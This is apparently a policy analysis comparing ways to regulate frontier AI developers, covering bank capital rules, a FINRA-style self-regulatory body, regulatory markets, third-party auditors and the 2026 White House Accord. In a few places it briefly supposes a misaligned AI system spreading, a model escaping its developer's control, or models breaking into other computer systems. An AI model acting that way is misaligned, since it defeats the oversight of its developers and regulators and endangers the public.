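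Firm-level regulation would also let supervisors examine how a company manages risk. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), financial firms make one named person responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee. AI companies could do the same for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers. However, much financial risk management developed to protect the firm itself, so a committee that reported only to shareholders could still neglect harm to everyone else.

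### Paying for supervision and agreeing on rules

Methods like these need skilled staff and good information. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, Paech and Cohen (2026) draw lessons for digital regulation from case studies of the 2008 crisis and digital finance. They identify six difficulties: supervisors know less than firms, supervisors may not recognise systemic risk, rules adapt slowly, late intervention lets bad practices become established, rules may not work, and countries have trouble coordinating. Faster technology and opaque algorithms make these problems worse in digital markets. They conclude that governments will have to commit resources on the scale of the post-2008 reforms.

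In his own account of the paper, Paech recommends that regulators require information before a crisis, have the power to act on a forecast of harm, and treat activities that create the same risks alike, whatever their legal form. For AI, the last of these could mean applying the same rules to an autonomous agent whether its developer sold it as a product or kept it as an internal research tool. The recommendations support well-funded supervision, but a government could follow all of them without adopting a capital rule for AI.

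Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, offered financial regulation as a model for AI in January 2024. His main concern was international cooperation. He told the Financial Times that the world was less likely to find the right solution without a coordinated response, as Prakash reported in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (2024). He thought governments could draw on financial regulators' experience "to a certain extent". He was recommending the way those regulators cooperate, so his remarks don't support a capital requirement for AI developers.

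The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Mehta proposes the same arrangement for AI, with common reporting standards and a separate regulator in each country. But according to Nairametrics (2024), Hernández de Cos also said that geopolitics was making common agreements harder to reach. Paech adds that after 2008 financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as their goal, while governments disagree about the goal of digital regulation. Some care most about privacy or competition, others about free expression or innovation. A narrow agreement to report dangerous AI incidents would avoid many of these disputes.

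### Irreversible losses, missing data and the failure of 2008

If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, a capital reserve could compensate some survivors but not bring anyone back. Banks also have a lender of last resort, a central bank that can supply money to the whole system in a panic, but Mehta sees no equivalent once a misaligned AI system has spread. Liquidity rules require systemically important banks to be able to survive for 30 days so that governments have time to coordinate, whereas INSEAD Knowledge argues that a serious AI crisis would call for a response within a day.

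This is a decisive objection to relying on capital for compensation, but it doesn't apply to most of bank supervision. Examiners and stress tests are meant to find trouble early, and Mehta's controls would restrict a risky model before it did any damage. The lack of a rescuer strengthens the case for prevention, provided that supervisors can recognise a dangerous model in time.

Another difficulty is the lack of data. Banks have decades of records on borrowers who failed to repay, and INSEAD Knowledge notes that financial firms and regulators can also study past crises, while AI has no comparable history. But bank rules also depend on judgement, because records of ordinary defaults are little help in predicting the rare collapse that capital is supposed to cover. Danielsson and Uthemann's *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) calls financial crises "infrequent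 and unique". Still, bank supervisors know how a bank fails, and they can work out its losses if house prices drop by a third. Nobody can do the same for a $1 trillion AI accident. Regulators could collect useful figures on frequent harms such as fraud and service failures, and a capital rule or compulsory insurance might start with those.

Several banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 had recently reported more capital than the rules required. Large banks could use their own models to calculate risk weights, which gave them a reason to choose favourable assumptions. If the bank in the earlier example persuaded its supervisor that its assets should have a risk weight of 25% instead of 50%, its required capital would fall from 40 to 20 without any change in its loans.

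The reformed rules limit this. A bank's own calculation can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. In this example that floor is 362.5, so the bank must hold at least 29 in capital. Mehta proposes a similar defence for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, disclosure of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. Such a floor helps only if the standard method is roughly right, and regulators have never tested a standard method for scoring an AI system's autonomy.

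Defenders of bank regulation can point to the financial system's stability after the reforms. According to Nairametrics, Hernández de Cos believes cooperation among regulators kept the system stable through a pandemic and two wars. That is some evidence that the system improved, but central banks also lent enormous sums in 2020, so better rules don't fully explain the stability. An AI regulator would have no equivalent of central bank lending to rely on.

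Tighter rules can also move risk to places supervisors aren't watching, as happened with shadow banking. Luke Budka, an AI director quoted by Verdict, doubted that finance could be a blueprint for AI because hundreds of thousands of language models already ran on personal computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but they think leading firms would still need special oversight.

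Close supervision could itself be abused. An examiner inside a frontier developer would see capabilities the government might want to use, which is seldom true of a bank's loans. Mehta warns that officials could demand backdoors or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. The proposal would therefore restrict how officials could use reported data, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it.

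## A self-regulatory organisation for AI: the FINRA model

FINRA, the first-line regulator of American stockbrokers, is a private body, whereas bank examiners work for the government. It is funded by industry fees and can expel its members from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can overrule it. This kind of body is called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Congress has also set up SROs for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

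The idea of "a FINRA for AI" appeared in a law student's article in April 2026 and had reached the office of the White House chief of staff by July, although some of its later supporters may have come up with it independently.

### How FINRA works

The student was Mark Thomas, then at Harvard Law School. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) starts with the current position of brokers. A company that wants to list its shares can choose among stock exchanges, which are also SROs. But broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, must belong to FINRA to do business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

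A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale revision needs public comment and SEC approval before it takes effect, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent bar. A firm that loses its case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

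The SEC also requires that most of FINRA's governors come from outside the industry. The board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, so if the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win.

Thomas thinks this arrangement solves a problem that AI developers also have. A developer that tests its models for longer loses customers to rivals that don't, and an agreement among rivals to test for longer might break antitrust law. His example is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development. Compulsory membership would put every developer under the same rule, and the statute would protect them when they cooperated on safety. Racing developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the SRO would add the missing penalty for defecting.

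He adds two practical advantages. People who build frontier models could write better rules than regulators and revise them faster, because they know things about the models that regulators don't. A private body could also pay market salaries, which the civil service can't.

### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google's white paper adopted FINRA's structure and called the result a "FARO".

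Meanwhile, the government was regulating developers without a settled procedure. That month it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called the measures excessive.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. He proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, with independent technical experts on its board. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would be required to sell a model in the US once the process had been shown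 to work.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which a new AI regulator would report to the SEC. The story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but he had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, which tests it would run and what the SEC would do.

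Officials presented the plan to Trump and to leading developers in mid-August. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then told Trump that he opposed it, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. Hassabis's review could take about a month, and Zuckerberg had already argued in an August essay that delaying a model by even that long would put American leadership over China at risk.

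By September the White House was weighing the FINRA plan against a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. The investor David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, proposed the film-style scheme, and Elon Musk supported it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Musk had praised Hassabis's plan in July.

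Neither option had been adopted by early December. After six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton knows the FINRA model well because he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term (ETV Bharat, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might let the industry form an SRO for safety and security standards.

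According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due by about 1 February 2027. In public, Clayton has talked more about making developers report incidents than about who should write their rules. News reports up to early December mention no decision on Bessent's plan.

### Thomas's design

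Most of these proposals left the details open. Thomas's July article supplies them and changes several parts of what he suggested in April.

| | FINRA | Thomas's body for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 broker-dealers | Perhaps a dozen developers |
| Supervisor | SEC | An agency built from part of CAISI |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Two or three more independent than industry governors |
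| Funding | Fees from the industry | A levy on computing power |
| Main work | Examining how firms and brokers behave | Testing models and auditing developers |

Any company that maintains a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP would have to join. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market exceeded that figure in July. The supervisor would control the threshold so that members could not set it to suit themselves, and would eventually replace it with a test of capability. It could also designate as a member any company that had plainly organised itself to avoid joining. Some very capable models need far less compute than the threshold, a weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan found in California's vetoed bill, which used the same number. Thomas concedes that the threshold is imprecise. Anthropic's framework adds a financial test. It covers developers of very large models only if their yearly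 AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Thomas rejects the SEC as the supervisor because, although it knows more than anyone about overseeing SROs, it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff, keep it in the Commerce Department and separate it from the standards institute that now houses CAISI. He doesn't expect it to be independent of the White House. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any independence has to come from the SRO's private board.

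That makes the choice of board members important. In April Thomas proposed giving each member company a seat. In July he proposed that the companies together elect a smaller number of industry governors, which would make it harder for one firm to push through rules that suit only itself. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants independent governors whom both sides respect. But on a board the size of FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate by withholding their votes, so the firms could screen out anyone likely to be hard on them.

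An SRO might write one set of rules and then stop, so Thomas would let the supervisor require more, by combining two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject, but can't impose consequences if the response is poor. The SEC can add to or delete from an SRO's rules. The AI supervisor could demand a rule by a legal deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. To stop a political appointee from taking over the drafting, the law would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could intervene, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes.

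Thomas's April article gives an example of enforcement in which a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer must then run further tests and, if the results are poor, add safeguards or hold the model back. If the developer releases it anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company, and the supervisor can sue if the SRO does nothing. In July he extends the tests to models that developers use only internally, and has staff audit data selection, training and monitoring after release. He also shifts some power to the supervisor, which would handle most suspensions of released models and large fines, while the SRO would order extra testing or closer monitoring.

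This work requires highly paid staff, and Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If those customers spent $200 billion a year (an illustrative figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to pay 200 such engineers but cover no other costs. The levy is meant to keep the SRO from depending on any one developer, but it does this less well where a large provider of computing power, such as Google, also develops frontier models.

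Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the American version. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no seller to hold responsible, so the duty would fall on whoever deploys it. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and a company deploying one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could evade these rules, but he expects them to cover most business use, which he thinks accounts for much of the risk.

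### How authority moved to the SEC

Thomas proposes an organisation much like today's FINRA, but FINRA's history raises doubts about whether a private regulator stays private. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents that history as a warning.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" and hope never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. After experience showed how much these private bodies were missing, Congress in 1975 required federal approval or review of many more of their rules and penalties, and gave the SEC greater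 power to change their rules or write its own.

The private organisations kept their staff and daily work, but the SEC increasingly decided their rules. Cato calls this federalisation and expects an AI body with broad powers to come under the same pressure, because blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars.

The same history can support a different conclusion. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and an agency that supervises it. If that is right, the 1975 reforms repaired the model. Thomas could accept this reading, since the supervisor in his design would have strong powers from the start. Even so, within three months he moved the heaviest penalties in that design from the SRO to the government, a partial shift of the kind Cato describes.

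Starting with voluntary membership has a precedent in finance. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy points to the 1983 date in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) as a reason to begin with a voluntary body for AI and learn what works. But the AI industry replaces its products every few months and can't wait 45 years for those lessons.

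### Private power and the Constitution

Part of the pressure for federal control comes from the courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give a private body coercive government power without supervision. The body may help to regulate if it remains subordinate to public officials who make the final decisions. The more power it has over people who never agreed to its authority, the more closely those officials must supervise it.

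*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested whether the SEC must review an expulsion before it takes effect. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A later appeal might do little to help a firm that had already been forced out of business. According to Hoefer, FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

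In 2020 Congress created a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety in horseracing. An appeals court in New Orleans held in 2022 that the law was unconstitutional because the commission could approve or reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress then gave the commission the power to change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected that the authority could begin enforcement and largely carry it out on its own. Other appeals courts have upheld the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for further consideration.

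A cautious Congress would therefore let the supervisor rewrite an AI body's rules and review severe penalties before they took effect. Cato's main argument is that these safeguards take away the speed that justified using a private body. A lightly supervised SRO exercises public power for which nobody is accountable, while a heavily supervised one acquires the approvals, appeals and delays of a federal agency.

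How much the delay matters depends on whether people can use the model in the meantime. Suppose tests show that a model already on sale can help someone make a pathogen, and the agency needs 60 days to review an order suspending it. If the model stays on sale during the review, the public bears the risk. If the law instead forbids release until the SRO issues a certificate, the developer bears the burden of waiting, which is what Zuckerberg objects to. The choice is easier with a broker, because a few more weeks of a dishonest firm's trading will rarely harm people who have no dealings with it. Cato suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a model may stay in use under temporary safeguards.

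Thomas's answer relies on FINRA's two routes for new rules. Updates to benchmarks and testing methods could take effect at once, though the supervisor could suspend them later, and only larger changes would need approval. He also notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit. This would preserve much of the SRO's speed. But the line between minor and major changes is harder to draw for AI. If the SRO lowers the score at which a model counts as dangerous from 60 to 50, it changes only a number in a test but may block a rival's most valuable product. Courts would probably want an official to approve that. Cato's argument therefore limits most of the SRO's speed advantage to changes in testing methods.

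Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises an objection that more supervision would not resolve. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint those who wield significant executive power, usually with the Senate's consent, or Congress to provide expressly for another form of appointment. FINRA's officials enforce federal law without any such appointment. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a court brief. The argument may well fail, but if it succeeded, it would undo the part of the design that Thomas values most, which is a private board whose members the president can't remove.

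### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms by Hoefer's count, and no single broker can dominate it. An AI body might have only a handful of members, including some of the richest companies in the world, and they would help choose the board and lend staff to write the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. It also warns that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which changes a board's outlook but not its formal balance. On a board split 12 to 10, two such governors could shift the majority.

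FINRA's record is disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. Thomas draws lessons from past scandals. In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high, and the SEC responded by requiring more public members on the governing board. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. Both changes came after investors had lost money, but Thomas argues that AI regulation must prevent harm because some of it can't be undone.

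Thomas's better reply is that small numbers also make supervision easier. Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, but a dozen developers would each get close attention from the supervisor, the press and one another. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, because a given rule burdens some firms more than others and someone will always gain from its enforcement. This is plausible for a rule that two developers already follow and a third does not, but less so for a rule that would delay every member by three months, since none would gain an advantage by supporting it. A developer worried about safety might support it anyway, but the SRO was supposed to work without relying on its members' concern for safety.

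Large developers could also write rules to keep out small ones. Thomas thinks this risk is less serious for AI than for family-run brokerages, because anyone who trains a frontier model already spends billions on compute and can afford the paperwork. That reasoning applies only to the cost of complying, and a rule written around existing members' methods could still shut out a well-funded new company with a different approach. The public comment period would give such a company a chance to object.

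### Known misconduct and unknown hazards

A FINRA examiner looking for churning, in which a broker trades a customer's account too often to collect commissions, has a definition of the offence and a long line of decided cases to work from, and needs only the trading records. FINRA does little vetting of investments before they go on sale. The proposed AI body would spend much of its time assessing new products before release for dangers that may never have occurred.

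The science needed for that task isn't settled. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, that test results have unreported uncertainty, and that a certificate means little for a system that changes after the test. The results are also more sensitive than those of FINRA's examinations, which have never produced a national security secret. An evaluator with early access to every frontier model would hold many such secrets and would be a prime target for foreign spies.

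Thomas sees the unsettled science as a reason to have an SRO. Congress would only have to create a body in which experts could work out the details and revise them, rather than define safe AI in a law that soon went out of date. This deals well with the problem of legislating too early, but less well with the problem of measurement, because the experts can revise a test quickly and still not know what a passing score proves. A government agency would have the same difficulty, though, so the objection counts against any system that certifies models before release.

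FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed, as well as its own rules, but no comparable federal law covers frontier AI. An SRO created before such a law would have to define both the offences and what counts as evidence of them. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation "can be a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't replace one.

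### Several specialised bodies or one public agency

Cato would divide the FINRA role among several specialised private bodies. An evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, each under officials who already know the field. The private bodies would compete to develop better tests and could audit one another. A federal agency would still issue any order that forces a company to hand over records, suspends a model or shuts a developer out of the market, or would promptly review the order before it took effect. This arrangement is easier to defend in court because the private bodies would mostly do technical work.

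The same frontier model may write computer code and advise a biologist, so its developer would face several evaluators with different tests and deadlines. The developer might also steer a borderline case towards the most lenient evaluator, and Cato admits that Congress would have to prevent this. A model that escaped its developer's control would fall under no existing department. Cato would make CAISI responsible for questions that don't fit a single field, as well as for the thresholds and the minimum standard every evaluator must meet. CAISI would then do much of what a single regulator does.

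The Council on Foreign Relations would divide the work by function instead. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. This addresses the credit-rating problem more directly than Thomas's levy, since the people who set the standard would not depend on money from the companies that have to meet it. But standard-setting would lose the ready supply of industry money.

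Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new public agency. They argue that the US has accumulated "regulatory debt" by governing new technologies with laws written for other purposes, and that rules for a few frontier developers would not address the underlying problems. AI depends on data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, all of which Congress left largely unregulated. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. An SRO of AI developers would be a poor choice for the last two tasks, because its members would be writing rules against their own market power. Thomas limits his proposed SRO to catastrophic risks, so it would not take on those tasks or matters such as copyright and lost jobs.

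Thomas's case against a public agency rests on what he expects Congress to do. In theory, Congress could let an agency pay $1 million salaries, fund it through a levy on industry and exempt it from the usual rulemaking timetable. Thomas says Congress has never given a direct regulator that combination, but has repeatedly given it to SROs. He also thinks an SRO could win votes from both sides, since the industry would get one national rulebook instead of many state laws, and safety advocates would get rules with penalties.

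The November elections, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, make that bargain harder to strike. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws. That change would deny the industry much of what Thomas's bargain offers. The bill covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold, but it relies on independent audits and lets the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists another bill that would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Anthropic's draft bill has outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts.

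The administration could still start without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, protect it from antitrust law and buy AI only from companies that follow its standards. A developer that refused to join, or left when a rule became expensive, would lose only government contracts. For a company with mostly private customers, that may cost less than letting a rival release its model first.

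## Auditors, insurers and courts as models

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would be a single private body that writes rules for a whole industry. Other proposals rely on private parties who lose money if they judge a risk badly: auditors who need clients, insurers who set premiums, and developers who face lawsuits. The premise is that the state can't know enough about frontier models to regulate them well, so it should make someone with better information measure the risk and pay if the measurement is wrong.

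American policy in June 2026 gave this premise some support. The government was holding back new models, and Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get one approved. Private evaluators also lack an agreed standard, but competing for work would give them a commercial reason to develop one.

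### Regulatory markets

The most developed version comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

The government first chooses an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits. They develop their own ways to achieve the outcome, such as red-teaming protocols, benchmarks or monitoring hardware. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose among them based on cost and efficiency. The private regulator supervises the developer directly, while officials check whether the private regulators are achieving the outcomes and can withdraw their licences if they aren't.

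Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on price and convenience but not on how well they achieve the public goal. A developer would often prefer a lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on whether officials can tell which regulators are failing. They can do this for crashes, which happen often enough to count, but it is harder to do for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose the government wants the yearly probability of a catastrophe kept below 1%. One private regulator holds its clients to 0.5%, and a cheaper one lets them reach 5%. The cheaper one still has a 77% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. Officials would probably see no difference between the two after those five years, and developers would have moved to the cheaper one.

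Paying private regulators is another difficulty. *Both eyes open* (2023) models regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread when people copy the more successful ones. If the government rewards private regulators only for catching unsafe developers, developers learn to behave well when regulators make an effort. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing extra and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government would still need capable evaluators of its own to discover what the regulators missed.

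### California's laws on auditors

Ball adapted regulatory markets to frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met the standards of a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

California adopted a weaker version of this approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in the state to register from 2029. These audits assess the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors that want to become "independent verification organizations".

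The independence rules are fairly strict. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take on a job if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must also keep their reports for at least ten years.

But no developer has to buy an audit, which is the main difference from a regulatory market. Developers have an incentive to buy one because it can help limit their legal liability. California also asks auditors to check compliance with laws such as SB 53, instead of setting an outcome for them to achieve. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its framework without establishing that the framework was any good.

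On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. In the same order, he raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. OpenAI has endorsed the federal FRONTIER Act and its compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### The White House Accord and company accounts

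The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on auditors. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they might break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should read both sets of findings and make sure someone fixes the problems.

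American companies listed on the stock market have a similar arrangement for their accounts. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Managers must now assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor.

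No signatory appears to have made this comparison in public, though outsiders have made similar ones. National Law Review likens the accord to the independent testing that public companies and banks already use. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk, in *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, that the accord mirrors the way organisations manage financial risk. The link to Enron is an inference from the structure of the two arrangements, and it is useful mainly because Sarbanes-Oxley contains several things that the accord leaves out.

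| | Company accounts since 2002 | Regulatory market | California | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company buy an audit? | Yes, if listed | Yes | No | No, but signatories agree they should |
| Who approves the auditors? | A federal oversight board registers and inspects them | The government licenses them | The state registers them and gives some a credential | Nobody |
| What do they check? | Accounts and the controls behind them | Progress towards public outcomes | Controls needed to comply with state law | Controls on models |
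| What backs the system? | SEC action, lawsuits, prison for knowingly certifying false accounts | Penalties for developers, loss of licence for regulators | State law and a possible effect on liability | Reputation, and perhaps consumer protection law |

The accord has no equivalent of financial auditing's oversight board, penalties or independently written accounting standards. Twelve days before the signing, Stavros Gadinis had proposed independent standard-setting as well as auditing, instead of an agency under White House control (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). Under the accord, the companies promise to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves.

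The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this flexibility has advantages. Developers can choose a skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the promises are worded so loosely that they are hard to break. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet.

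The companies made more specific commitments on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, but the auditor's findings may stay private because the accord doesn't require companies to publish the reports.

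### When the client pays the examiner

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the most respected in the world. In 2000 it earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. A strict audit would have put both fees at risk. Andersen staff later destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

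Arthur Andersen's conduct at Enron is hard to explain if auditors protect their reputations. The fees Enron paid were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to give up the client. But the Houston partners who handled the account had much more to lose if Enron left. An AI auditor would be in the partners' position, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers to work for. An auditor with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left.

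Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, because issuers of mortgage-backed securities could take their business elsewhere if an agency looked too strict. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Financial rules also obliged many investors to hold highly rated securities, so issuers needed ratings, accurate or not. This counts against regulatory markets in particular, because a law that made every developer buy an audit would create the same kind of guaranteed demand.

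One remedy is to separate the auditor from people with a stake in the result. Sarbanes-Oxley barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that employees of private AI regulators sell their holdings in developers, and that the law limit the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules address personal interests, but auditors still want to keep their clients.

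A stronger remedy is to have someone else assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the control group hired their own auditors as usual. The other plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that other technicians would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their emissions.

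This is good evidence that independence changes what auditors report, but the experiment also depended on measurable emissions. A second technician could measure the same chimney and compare the figures, whereas two honest, competent AI evaluators could still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Assigning auditors and pooling their fees would be worthwhile because it would remove the reason to lie about a test result, but it wouldn't make the test more informative.

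Assigning auditors is also politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate mortgage-backed and similar securities, but the final law replaced the plan with a study. A government that assigned AI auditors might abuse that power by excluding evaluators it distrusts. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Trump administration officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified safety evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development.

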